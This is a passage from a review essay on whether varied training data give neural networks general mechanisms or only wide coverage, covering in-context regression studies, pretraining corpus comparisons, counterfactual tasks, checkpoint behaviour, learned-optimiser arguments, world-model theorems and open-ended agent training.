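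To separate the two kinds of variety, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, combining 12 angles with between 4 and 2,048 tasks. With few tasks, a network memorised them and failed even on new lines from the region it was trained on. With many tasks from a narrow region, it handled new lines there but not elsewhere. It generalised to the whole sphere only with many tasks spread widely. The number and spread of tasks also interacted, since a few tasks spread over a large region gave poor results even inside it, probably because they were too far apart.

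The number of tasks needed in the earlier regression experiment grew with the number of dimensions, but the angle needed in this one hardly changed. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in a yes-or-no labelling task and in a task with curved functions. The angle varied from about 60° to 135° depending on how they set up the problem, so 120° is not a universal constant.

### Which new tasks are within reach

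The most recent theory describes new tasks by the directions they share with old ones. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also studies line-fitting. Suppose each input has 20 numbers, and some training lines depend only on the first five while others depend only on the next five. Kwon and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer trained on both groups will also fit lines that depend on all ten, although it has never seen one.

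The network fails on lines that depend on the other ten numbers. If a new family of lines is tilted at an angle $\theta$ away from the directions covered in training, then even with unlimited examples the network's error is $\sin^2\theta$ times the error from always answering zero. This is 25% at 30° and 100% at 90°. Ordinary transformers behaved the same way in experiments. The idea also held for cosine waves. A transformer trained on three separate waves could fit mixtures of them, while one trained on a single wave could not fit the others.

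Kwon and colleagues use this to explain reports that in-context learning extends beyond the training tasks, since the new tasks may lie within the span of the old ones. But it doesn't fully explain the experiments on the sphere. Even the narrowest region there contains lines that lean a little in each of the ten directions, so by this theory every network should have generalised everywhere. The theory assumes a simplified form of attention and lines scattered evenly around zero, whereas a full transformer can also learn that all its training lines lean towards one pole. Covering the right directions therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for generalisation.

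Overlap between groups of tasks also affects how fast a network learns. If two groups share some directions, the network learns the shared ones first and then learns the rest quickly. In Kwon and colleagues' approximate analysis, this shortens the main phase of training by at most about 17%. There is no speedup if the groups share no directions or are identical.

It also matters how strongly the training tasks represent each direction. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* derives a measure of the mismatch between the directions that are prominent in training and those that the test relies on. In a small transformer, this measure ranked test sets by difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.99. A much simpler comparison of the two sets of directions reached 0.96, so the refinements add little predictive power. A standard measure of similarity reached only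 0.39.

The same theory shows that adding training tasks can increase the error on new ones when the test depends on directions that are weak in the training data. With more tasks, the model probably learns more precisely how little those directions usually matter, and so gives less weight to evidence for them. When there are few training tasks, concentrating them on the strongest directions can work better than matching the test mix, although too much concentration does harm and the advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

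Adding the wrong kind of variety can therefore fail to make a network more general, or make it worse on the tasks that matter. Variety helps when it makes a shortcut fail during training, as varied filler lengths do, or when it supplies directions that new tasks will need. For regression lines, a researcher can list the possible shortcuts and directions in advance. Nobody knows how to do this for ordinary text, where a new document might remove a shortcut, add a direction or repeat what thousands of others already contain.

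## Does broad text give language models general mechanisms or only wide coverage?

Nobody can list the tasks in ordinary text, so researchers have to work backwards from what trained language models can do. Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, offer two conjectures about why breadth helps. One is that a model that has to do well on many tasks learns how to learn, so it can work out a new task from a few examples. The other is coverage, meaning that broader training data are more likely to contain something close to any given test case, so a model can succeed without a method that would work on cases unlike its training data.

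A model that can turn English sentences into pirate slang after seeing three examples may have inferred the rule from them, or its training data may contain so much pirate slang that the examples only indicate which kind of text to produce. Broader data should raise the score in either case, but only a model that infers rules from examples should do well on an invented slang whose rules appear in no training document.

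Miranda and colleagues' experiments test the first conjecture only indirectly. They measured a dataset's diversity as the average distance between its tasks, and compared two ways of training on 21 benchmarks, mostly for recognising images from a few examples. One was ordinary pretraining, with the last layer refitted for each new task. The other was meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. Meta-learning did slightly better on the more diverse datasets and slightly worse on the others, but the average differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation. They found no difference between the two methods with a small language model trained on web text. At most, these results show that explicit practice at adapting helps a little more when the data are diverse. They don't show that ordinary pretraining on diverse data produces the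 ability to adapt, and Miranda and colleagues left coverage for future work.

### Dense sampling without general rules

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) make the fullest case for something like coverage in *Direct-fit to nature*, and they apply it to brains as well as networks. They think both fit very many adjustable connections to very many examples, then handle new cases by interpolating between old ones. On this view, neither has to discover the rules that generated those examples.

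They demonstrate the idea with a network of about 180,000 weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave with $x$ between −5 and 5. On new points within that range, its predictions lay almost exactly on the wave. For $x$ between 5 and 15 or between −15 and −5, they were badly wrong, although a single parameter describes the whole curve. The researchers then trained the same network on 30,000 points from the full range of a curve that followed the sine wave only in the middle and varied arbitrarily on both sides. It predicted new points well everywhere, whereas a sine rule worked out from the middle would have given wrong predictions on both sides.

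Hasson and colleagues' main practical example is face recognition. A network trained on 200 million photographs of eight million people could recognise people who were not among them. They expect the same network to do poorly on East Asian faces if its training set contains only Western ones, so they attribute its success to how densely and widely the photographs sample human faces. They compare this to evolution, which also fits organisms to their surroundings without representing any principles. The resulting species may die out when moved to a different niche.

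It is hard to say what counts as "between" old cases. On a line this is obvious, but a photograph in their example is 145,200 numbers. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that in more than about 100 dimensions, new data points almost never fall inside the region that the training points enclose. The face network avoids this problem by converting each photograph into a list of 128 numbers that puts pictures of the same person close together. But it had to learn this conversion, and if a network's own representation determines what is close, any success can count as interpolation. Even column addition would qualify, because a network that adds correctly could represent 51 + 38 as a neighbour of every other sum with the same digits and carries.

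So coverage is testable only if "close" is defined by the training data themselves, for example by shared words, format or kind of problem. If it is defined that way, removing the text most similar to a task should hurt performance on that task the most, and models should do badly on unusual versions of familiar tasks. The documents responsible for a correct answer should contain that answer or something very similar. A model also shouldn't need to use the same internal machinery for unrelated subjects.

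### Adding and removing sources

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, tested which kinds of text produce in-context learning. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on different parts of a Korean corpus. In one test, they gave the model a passage from Korean Wikipedia with four answered questions and asked it a fifth.

| Training text | Distinct tokens | Exactly right answers |
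|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer site | 27 billion | 4.9% |
| Encyclopaedias | 1.7 billion | 0.7% |
| Question-and-answer site and encyclopaedias | 28.7 billion | 42.1% |
| Online communities | 82.5 billion | 3.1% |
| Online communities and question-and-answer site | 109.5 billion | 38.5% |
| Online communities and news | 150 billion | 9.0% |
| Sample of blogs | 27 billion | 10.9% |
| Sample of the whole corpus | 6 billion | 36.7% |

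Nearly all of these models processed about 150 billion tokens, repeating the smaller corpora as often as necessary, though the encyclopaedia model stopped early because it had begun to overfit. Adding 1.7 billion tokens of encyclopaedia text to the question-and-answer site raised the score from 5% to 42%, a gain that can hardly come from the extra quantity. A model trained on 6 billion tokens from the whole corpus also did better than one trained on 27 billion from blogs alone. But breadth depends on more than the number of sources, since a model trained on 54 billion tokens of blogs scored 49%, close to the 56% from the whole corpus. Blogs cover many subjects, and a large enough collection of them apparently provides most of the benefit of the whole corpus.

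Coverage plausibly explains why the best pair did well, since the encyclopaedias contain the kind of passage in the test and the other site contains questions with answers. But a mixture of that site and online communities did almost as well without any encyclopaedias. Shin and colleagues suggest that predicting several kinds of text amounts to training on several tasks, which encourages a model to learn in context.

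Two other results separate the explanations better. The question-and-answer site gave better Korean-to-English translation than any other single source, although its model was poor at most other tests. About 2.5% of its entries are questions about English, many with paired sentences, so this looks like plain coverage. News text had a more surprising effect on sorting news headlines by topic. When the researchers added it to the best pair, the score rose from 38 to 52 if the model had no examples to follow, but fell from 43 to 28 if it had 70. Relevant text helped with the subject matter, but it didn't help the model use examples. (Scores on this task varied a lot between trials, so the size of the drop is uncertain.)

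In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in English with 28 models of 1.5 billion weights each. They trained some of the models without particular domains from a collection of 22 sources, then gave each model a little extra training on question-answering tasks from many fields. Books and varied web pages helped most, often more than text from the field being tested, and the best models used every source. This counts against the simplest version of coverage, in which a model benefits mainly from text that resembles the test.

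But Longpre and colleagues also found that models did worse on test data from before or after the period when their training text was collected. Extra training on the task didn't close the gap, which was wider for larger models. General skills don't seem to make up for missing knowledge of a particular year. Their experiments also removed documents, which changes the quantity of text as well as its breadth. They measured how well a model could be adapted to a task, which is little evidence of how it solves one.

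*Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a more tightly controlled experiment on artificial text, in which facts appear inside sentence templates. Each pair of runs used the same facts, templates and starting weights, and differed only in how diverse the data were. The researchers then copied one part of a network trained on diverse data into a new network, froze it, and trained the rest on less diverse data. Copying the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next word, made the new network learn faster even though its own data were less varied. Copying several other parts made little difference. So diversity probably helped here partly by improving the network's representation of the words to be predicted, which is neither a way of learning new tasks nor a stock of similar cases.

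*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much usable structure a model takes from its data. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve during training and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 6 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is two million bits. Random strings contain almost nothing to learn, so the estimate stays near zero however many different strings the data contain.

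Finzi and colleagues argue that when a model builds circuits to predict one kind of text, it can reuse them on apparently unrelated tasks, and that this may be why pretraining on text transfers more widely than pretraining on images. Breadth would then help when it adds new structure, even if no test case looks like the training text. They note that a high score on their measure of structure doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task, since the structure may be irrelevant to it.

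### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

The sum 48 + 76 is 124 in base ten and 135 in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The carrying procedure is nearly identical, but base-ten sums are common on the web and base-nine sums are rare. A model that has learned a general way of adding should do almost as well in base nine, while a model that depends on having seen similar sums should fail.

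In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on eleven pairs of tasks, each with a familiar version and one with changed rules, such as addition in base ten and in base nine. The models usually did better than chance on the unfamiliar versions, but considerably worse than on the familiar ones. Separate checks showed that misunderstanding the changed rules didn't explain most of the drop. People are slower in base nine too, so a drop doesn't prove that a model has no general method. But someone who knows how to carry can usually get the answer given enough time, and the models often didn't.

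Tom McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern in the same year with a simple cipher. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding procedure was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how likely the answer's wording was. Earlier, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues had found that models were better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in their pretraining data, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 could answer sums that almost never appeared in its training data, but it could have used a method that works better on familiar numbers.

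All these models are now several generations old. In 2024 McCoy's group repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model further trained in step-by-step reasoning. It did much better than they had on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word, though it was still more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text. The improvement is hard to attribute to broader pretraining alone, but it shows that some of the earlier failures were not permanent limits of models that start with broad pretraining.

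### Which documents and circuits produce an answer?

Another approach traces an answer back to the training data. Influence functions estimate how an answer would have changed if a particular document had counted for more in training. Roughly, a document has a large influence if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two language models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of five million pretraining documents. For factual questions, such as the name of a country's highest mountain, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line between two points, they rarely did. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to slope questions with different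 numbers, and many of the influential documents demonstrated the procedure, for example in computer code.

This coverage of methods goes well beyond coverage of answers. A model that uses other people's explanations of slopes to calculate a new slope has a mechanism that works on new numbers, but the finding isn't evidence that it could have invented the method. The evidence is also limited because the study sampled only a small part of the pretraining data and influence functions are approximations.

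Researchers can look inside a model to see whether it uses one mechanism for several subjects. In 2023 Jack Merullo and colleagues compared the circuits that a version of GPT-2 uses for two tasks that look different. One task is to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the other is to name the colour of an object from a list. About 78% of the attention heads (the units that move information between words) in one circuit were also in the other.

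In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a more specific case in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A component that helped add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model worked out the year of a journal volume, where the text had no plus sign, so the component is fairly general-purpose. The model's addition relies partly on a lookup table of single-digit sums, but column addition uses one too. Finding a memorised list inside a model therefore doesn't show that the whole mechanism is special-purpose.

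None of these tracing and circuit studies varied the breadth of pretraining. They show which mechanisms can form when a model trains on broad text, but a narrower corpus might have produced some of the same circuits. Applying the results from small networks to language models is also risky. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue that training on naturalistic data can produce qualitatively different generalisation from training in simplified settings.

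### Models that switch back and forth

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed models through pretraining and found that whether a model has general mechanisms can change within a short stretch of training. They used the OLMo 3 and Apertus model families, whose developers have released the training data and many intermediate versions of the models.

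One test gives a model 32 solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32, followed by a new one, such as 68 − 62. If the model does the subtraction it answers 6, and if it continues the sequence it answers 33. The OLMo 3 model with 32 billion weights got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its behaviour also switched back and forth on other tests. In one, the examples label film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped, and the model has to follow the examples instead of the usual meaning. In another, the model has to connect about 90 scattered facts about a historical figure. From two trillion tokens onwards, it could name one such figure about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions moved between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next.

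The switches seem to be more than ordinary noise. Scores on standard tests stayed steady, and a single further training step barely changed the results. Averaging the weights of five successive versions reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general circuits compete with shallow ones for the network's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training affects which ones prevail. In a small trial, they continued training one intermediate version separately on text that had coincided with general answers in the original run, on text that had coincided with shallow ones, and on randomly chosen text. The model mostly gave general answers in the first case and shallow ones in the second, but kept switching in the third.

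This complicates both explanations of why breadth helps. A model that goes from 0% to 82% on subtraction didn't learn to subtract in between, since it could already subtract 40 billion tokens earlier. The general mechanism was apparently still there, or easy to restore, and the prompt brought out a different one. The developers had shuffled the training data at random, so each stretch should have been about equally broad. Breadth by itself therefore can't explain why the model gave the general answer at one point and not at the next, although the researchers did not vary breadth.

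The "shallow" label is also debatable in the subtraction test. All 32 examples fit both subtracting and counting upwards, so a model that continues the sequence is using a rule that the examples support. That rule also works on new numbers and is useful in many documents. The answer is wrong because the final question is clearly a subtraction, but the error doesn't show that the model has only memorised cases.

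Comparing similar tasks gives better evidence against a single general ability. Two of the tests with reversed labels concern whether a film review is favourable, so a general mechanism for inferring labels from examples should work on both or fail on both. Across the saved versions of the model, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.43. Correlations between tests tended to be higher in larger models, which also gave the general answer more often. The OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights scored close to 0% throughout pretraining on a letter-counting test that the larger one sometimes passed.

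Differences between versions of a model saved during pretraining can affect how well it does after further training. Wen and colleagues picked one version that did well on their tests, after 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, after 4.9 trillion, and trained both further on mathematics. The earlier version then got 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8%, so more broad text had not made the model better at transferring what it learned. The comparison covers only a few versions chosen for their contrast, so it doesn't mean that longer pretraining usually hurts.

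### Proofs of open problems

In 2020 Hasson and colleagues wrote that inventing mathematical and logical systems seemed "out of reach" for models that fit data directly, though they allowed that higher reasoning might grow out of such fitting. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that in November OpenAI released AI solutions to two major problems in her field, including a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes.

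These results rule out the strong coverage view that a model can only reproduce or lightly adapt answers in its training data. No document contained these proofs, and a nearly correct proof fails because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. The proofs also go beyond the slope questions, where web pages explain the whole method and only the numbers are new.

A weaker reading is still possible, in which the individual steps resemble steps in published papers and only their combination is new. A computer that checks proofs can also make up for a good deal of unreliability in the model. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds. In 100,000 attempts, the model would produce two or three correct proofs on average, and a perfect checker would find them. This example doesn't describe how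 OpenAI's models worked, but it shows that a finished proof is weak evidence of how reliably a model reasons on any single attempt. However, a model that chose steps by surface resemblance alone would probably get far fewer than 90% of them right on a problem nobody had solved.

The proofs also don't show that broad pretraining made them possible. Frontier models get extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, and they can use a great deal of computation on a single problem. OpenAI's training data is private, so outsiders can't measure how much the proofs differ from the most similar material in it. Depth may also matter more than breadth in mathematics, since decades of papers, textbooks and checked proofs supply a great many techniques. A model trained on the same mathematics but without unrelated text such as cookbooks or court rulings might also have found the proofs.

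## Does training on many environments and goals favour a general search process?

A retargetable search is a process that looks for actions or plans that achieve a goal and still works when the goal changes. For example, one process might look for a proof, trying several lines of argument and dropping the ones that fail, and then look for a train route. Such a search would be about the most general mechanism a network could contain, and much broader than the general rules in the earlier experiments.

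### General rules without search

Ridge regression works on any line, but it does the same calculation every time and never compares candidate lines. Its goal, a close fit with fairly small slopes, is part of the formula. Minimizing the largest single error would require a different formula, which a network that had learned ridge regression would have to learn separately. The copying rule is just as fixed, since it only finds the earlier copy of an item and outputs its label.

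A satellite navigation system, by contrast, has a place to enter a destination, a map that shows where each turn leads, and a procedure for comparing routes. It can find a route to an address that no driver has entered before, as long as the map covers it.

A network can also search without being retargetable. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on line-fitting can work in steps that resemble gradient descent, with each layer improving the previous layer's estimate. This is arguably a search through possible lines, but it always minimises the squared error. So neither success on unseen tasks nor an internal search is enough to show that a network could pursue any goal it was given.

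### Why varied tasks might favour a learned optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the best-known argument that variety favours search, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks resemble the bottle cap in not searching, but training could produce a network that does its own searching.

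The argument measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Training has a budget of $P$ bits. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses to $N$ kinds of situation, in which case each kind gets only a share. Or it can spend them on building a search into the network, which then works at full strength on whatever situation comes up. If a search that contributes $x$ bits takes $f(x)$ bits to build, each situation gets a total of

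$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify $f$. For illustration, suppose that $P$ is 10,000 and that a search that contributes $x$ bits takes $x^2$ bits to build.

| Kinds of situation | Bits for each with tuning alone | Best size of search, in bits | Bits for each with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 10,000.25 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
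| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Search adds almost nothing when there is only one kind of situation, but with 1,000 kinds, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on search, which does ten times as well as tuning alone. Similarly, in Dridi and Lehmann's model of animal learning, learning spread when the world held far more challenges than the genes could store.

However, the formula assumes that each kind of situation needs a completely different policy. Column addition handles every sum, so $N$ is 1 for adding numbers, and the same is true of fitting regression lines. Variety should therefore favour search only when no single rule covers the cases, as in chess, where the best move depends on what can follow it in that position.

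Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a search can be a compressed version of a complicated policy. A route through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits to store, while a program that finds a way through any maze has a fixed length. If training favours short programs, it might produce the maze-solver even from a single maze. But a short, general program needn't search. A person who keeps one hand on the wall will get from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls all connect, without considering possible routes.

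They raise several objections to their own argument. Developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, so it may be more efficient to do the optimising during training and end up with "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". Search also takes time when the network runs. If each chess position allows 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 810,000 sequences. And gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partly formed one doesn't improve performance.

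In 2019 they thought that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on positions from 10 million games to predict the scores that a strong chess program gave to about 15 billion possible moves. It played at grandmaster level with no built-in search. Either the network had learned to look ahead, or stored heuristics can produce much stronger chess than people had assumed.

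### Which environments lead to general intelligence?

Even if a general mechanism would perform best in a varied environment, training may not find it. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, written by the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2020, focuses on this concern. According to the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments lead training straight towards general intelligence. The "hard paths" hypothesis holds that such environments are rare and that most training gets stuck on narrow skills, even when it combines many separate tasks.

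Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously mainly because of the history of AI. People had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but the systems built to play them could do little else. A training signal measures performance on the training tasks, so it doesn't directly reward a method that would work on very different ones.

Ngo argues that human evolution is weak evidence that intelligence can arise without a designed environment, because any beings who can ask the question will find that their own past was sufficient, however unusual it was. He imagines giving every animal species as many neurons as humans have, without any added weight or energy use, and letting them evolve for a hundred million years. He expects that most would never get as far as advanced mathematics, because some are too solitary for language to be useful and others have no limbs that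 could handle complex tools.

One commenter on Ngo's post argued that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator, and that researchers were short of computing power, not games. Ngo replied that better environments might still have brought more progress. Another commenter observed that human ancestors had to develop language from nothing, which is hard because speakers and listeners each need the other, whereas a network learns an existing language from its training text. Ngo agreed and changed the post. He also agreed that GPT-3, which had just come out, was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

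In the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (AXRP, 2022), Ngo put more weight on variety. He said that a system in a narrow domain can memorise heuristics, but that a wide range of environments, long tasks or scarce data require something that isn't just memorised. This is close to the argument from learned optimisers and has the same gap, since a procedure such as column addition isn't memorised but isn't search either.

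Later results don't clearly confirm either hypothesis. Models that began with text prediction have proved open conjectures, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of hard paths. But their developers added a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, and they chose the tasks carefully.

### What must an agent know to handle many changes or goals?

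A search needs some way to predict where actions lead. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Such a model specifies both which things tend to occur together and what would happen if something from outside changed one of them.

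The theorem's assumptions are fairly strong. The agent must make near-optimal decisions, without retraining, after outside changes to any relevant variable, though it may know what has changed. Its decision must not alter those variables, and the best decision must depend on them. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, and that the payoffs make this worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 40%. A researcher tells it that a machine will force rain with probability $p$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is $r$, the total chance is $p + (1-p)r$. An agent that starts taking the umbrella when $p$ reaches 25% must be acting as if

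$$0.25 + 0.75\,r = 0.40$$

so $r$ is 20%. The researcher can then force the sky to be cloudy and repeat the test. If the switching point moves, the agent's behaviour reflects an effect of cloud on rain. Enough questions of this kind recover the whole causal model. For an imperfect agent the recovered model contains errors, which grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that is small.

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a similar result in *General agents contain world models* (2025) for an agent that faces many goals in an environment whose rules never change. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. Goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

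Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. The goal gives the agent two options. It can step left and then pull the lever 100 times with at most 40 openings, or step right and then pull it 100 times with more than 40. If the lever works 30% of the time, a good agent steps left. If the goal says 20 in place of 40, it steps right. An optimal agent switches sides at about 30, so its first step gives away how often the lever works. If $P$ is the true probability, the theorem guarantees an estimate that is wrong by at most

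$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event that happens half the time and a $\delta$ of 10%, the limit is about 0.25 for goals of ten steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.007 for 10,001 steps. So longer goals require more accurate knowledge. Agents that only pursue immediate outcomes need no model, because even perfect behaviour on such goals doesn't determine the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke their assumptions, in a random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals but performed well on average, and the recovered model was still fairly accurate. Later theoretical work supports this. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good average performance, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the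 result to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything. Nayebi stresses that the training or test tasks determine which structure an agent needs, since it doesn't have to distinguish between states that no goal tests.

None of this shows that the agent searches. In the lever example, an agent could pass the test with a stored list of the right first step for each threshold. A researcher could work out the lever's probability from that list, although the list contains no predictions. The goals in the proof also have no deadline, so the agent could reach the lever by moving at random. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The term "world model" has become loose enough to allow this, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people can view any action policy as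 implicitly containing one.

A stored list of answers is unworkable for an agent that can handle every goal. Ten possible subgoals give 1,000 sequences of three, and about $10^{301}$ goals that can be met by completing any one of a chosen set of those sequences. Such an agent has to compute its answers, and searching over a world model is an obvious way to do that. But no real agent is good at every goal, and a set of heuristics might cover the goals that matter to it.

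Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain how planning and similar abilities arose in nature without special causes such as unpredictable food or a complex social life. The environment in their theorem never changes, so this explanation would rely on varied goals rather than varied conditions. But the theorem assumes an agent that is already competent at many multi-step goals, and it doesn't explain why selection would favour that competence.

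### Do agents from more environments do better in new ones?

The most direct test is to train agents on different numbers of environments and then try them in new ones. In 2020 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI did this with Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program, training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game. Agents trained on few levels did well on those and badly on new ones, and in some games it took about 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, adding levels eventually improved scores even on the training levels. In the regression experiments, by contrast, networks trained on more lines did worse on the lines they had trained on.

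New levels of one game still share a goal and most of the skills needed to reach it. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) varied both the landscape and the game in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent receives its goal as an input, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and the goal changes constantly during training. After training on 700,000 games, the final agent earned at least some reward in every held-out test task that a human could solve. It could also play hide and seek and capture the flag, which were not in its training.

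In one test, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp, a layout that never appeared in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown the objects to look for a hidden ramp, or because it had learned to move things around whenever it was stuck. Either way, it seems to have found the solution by trial and error in the world, not by imagining the slab as a ramp beforehand.

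The training program normally selected games continually to suit the agent's current ability. Without this selection, performance fell by about 65%, although the space of possible games was just as large. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor trained on a pool of 25 billion XLand tasks. Picking tasks uniformly from the pool again gave much worse results than selecting them. Scores rose with network size and with the richness of the training tasks.

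The successor improved with practice on more than 80% of unseen tasks, without any change to its weights. On 30 hand-made tasks, its scores rose with each attempt about as steeply as those of human players. But it couldn't solve a task that required using one object to move another, which people could do. That situation almost never arises in XLand, so the agent's ability to adapt was broad but still depended partly on what its training covered.

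In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on tens of millions of randomly generated physics puzzles built from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. Many of these puzzles were impossible or trivial, so the training method favoured those the agent solved about half the time. They then tested the agent on 74 hand-designed levels. It solved most of the small levels without practice and some of the medium ones, but its progress on the largest was slow and uneven.

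One hand-made level requires a car to back away from its target to build up enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on that level never succeeded in a billion steps. The broadly trained agent succeeded about 5% of the time before practising on the level, and reliably after a little practice. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only two of the 74 levels. Broad training usually gave a head start on new levels, but it slowed learning on at least one. Every level had the same goal, to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching red, so the agent never had to handle a new kind of goal.

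The clearest comparison between fewer and more environments concerns learning rules, the procedures by which an agent changes its behaviour after experience. People normally design these rules, but *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds them automatically. The system, Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, can run hundreds of agents in parallel, and it adjusts the rule they all learn by so that they earn more reward. Disco57, a rule discovered using 57 Atari games, beat the best human-designed rules on those games. It also worked well on benchmarks not used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack.

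The researchers then ran the discovery process on 103 environments, adding the 16 Procgen games and 30 three-dimensional tasks. The resulting rule, Disco103, was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks, including unseen ones. The larger set therefore produced a more general rule, but it's unclear whether the gain came from the number of environments or their variety, since the set nearly doubled in size and went from one type to three. Disco103 is also a rule for improving an agent over millions of steps, not a search for plans, and each agent still has to learn each new game.

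### Signs of search inside networks

Researchers can't tell from good scores in new environments whether an agent plans, so they have looked inside some networks. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get a box permanently stuck. The network had no built-in planner, but they found internal activity that represented the directions in which the agent would later push boxes. The network built these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed them when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered this activity, the agent followed the altered plan.

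In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found something similar in a strong chess network. They could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from the network's internal activity on a set of difficult positions. These two results are the best signs so far that training can produce look-ahead that nobody designed. But each network plays only one game, and neither study isolates the effect of training variety. A complicated game with millions of positions may be enough to produce planning, even without varied goals.

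Language models are a better place to look for replaceable goals. Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, it often picks possible rhyme words before starting a line, then writes towards one of them. When they replaced the planned word inside the network, the model wrote a different line that led to the new word. This is a small plan towards a replaceable goal, but it doesn't show a search through many alternatives.

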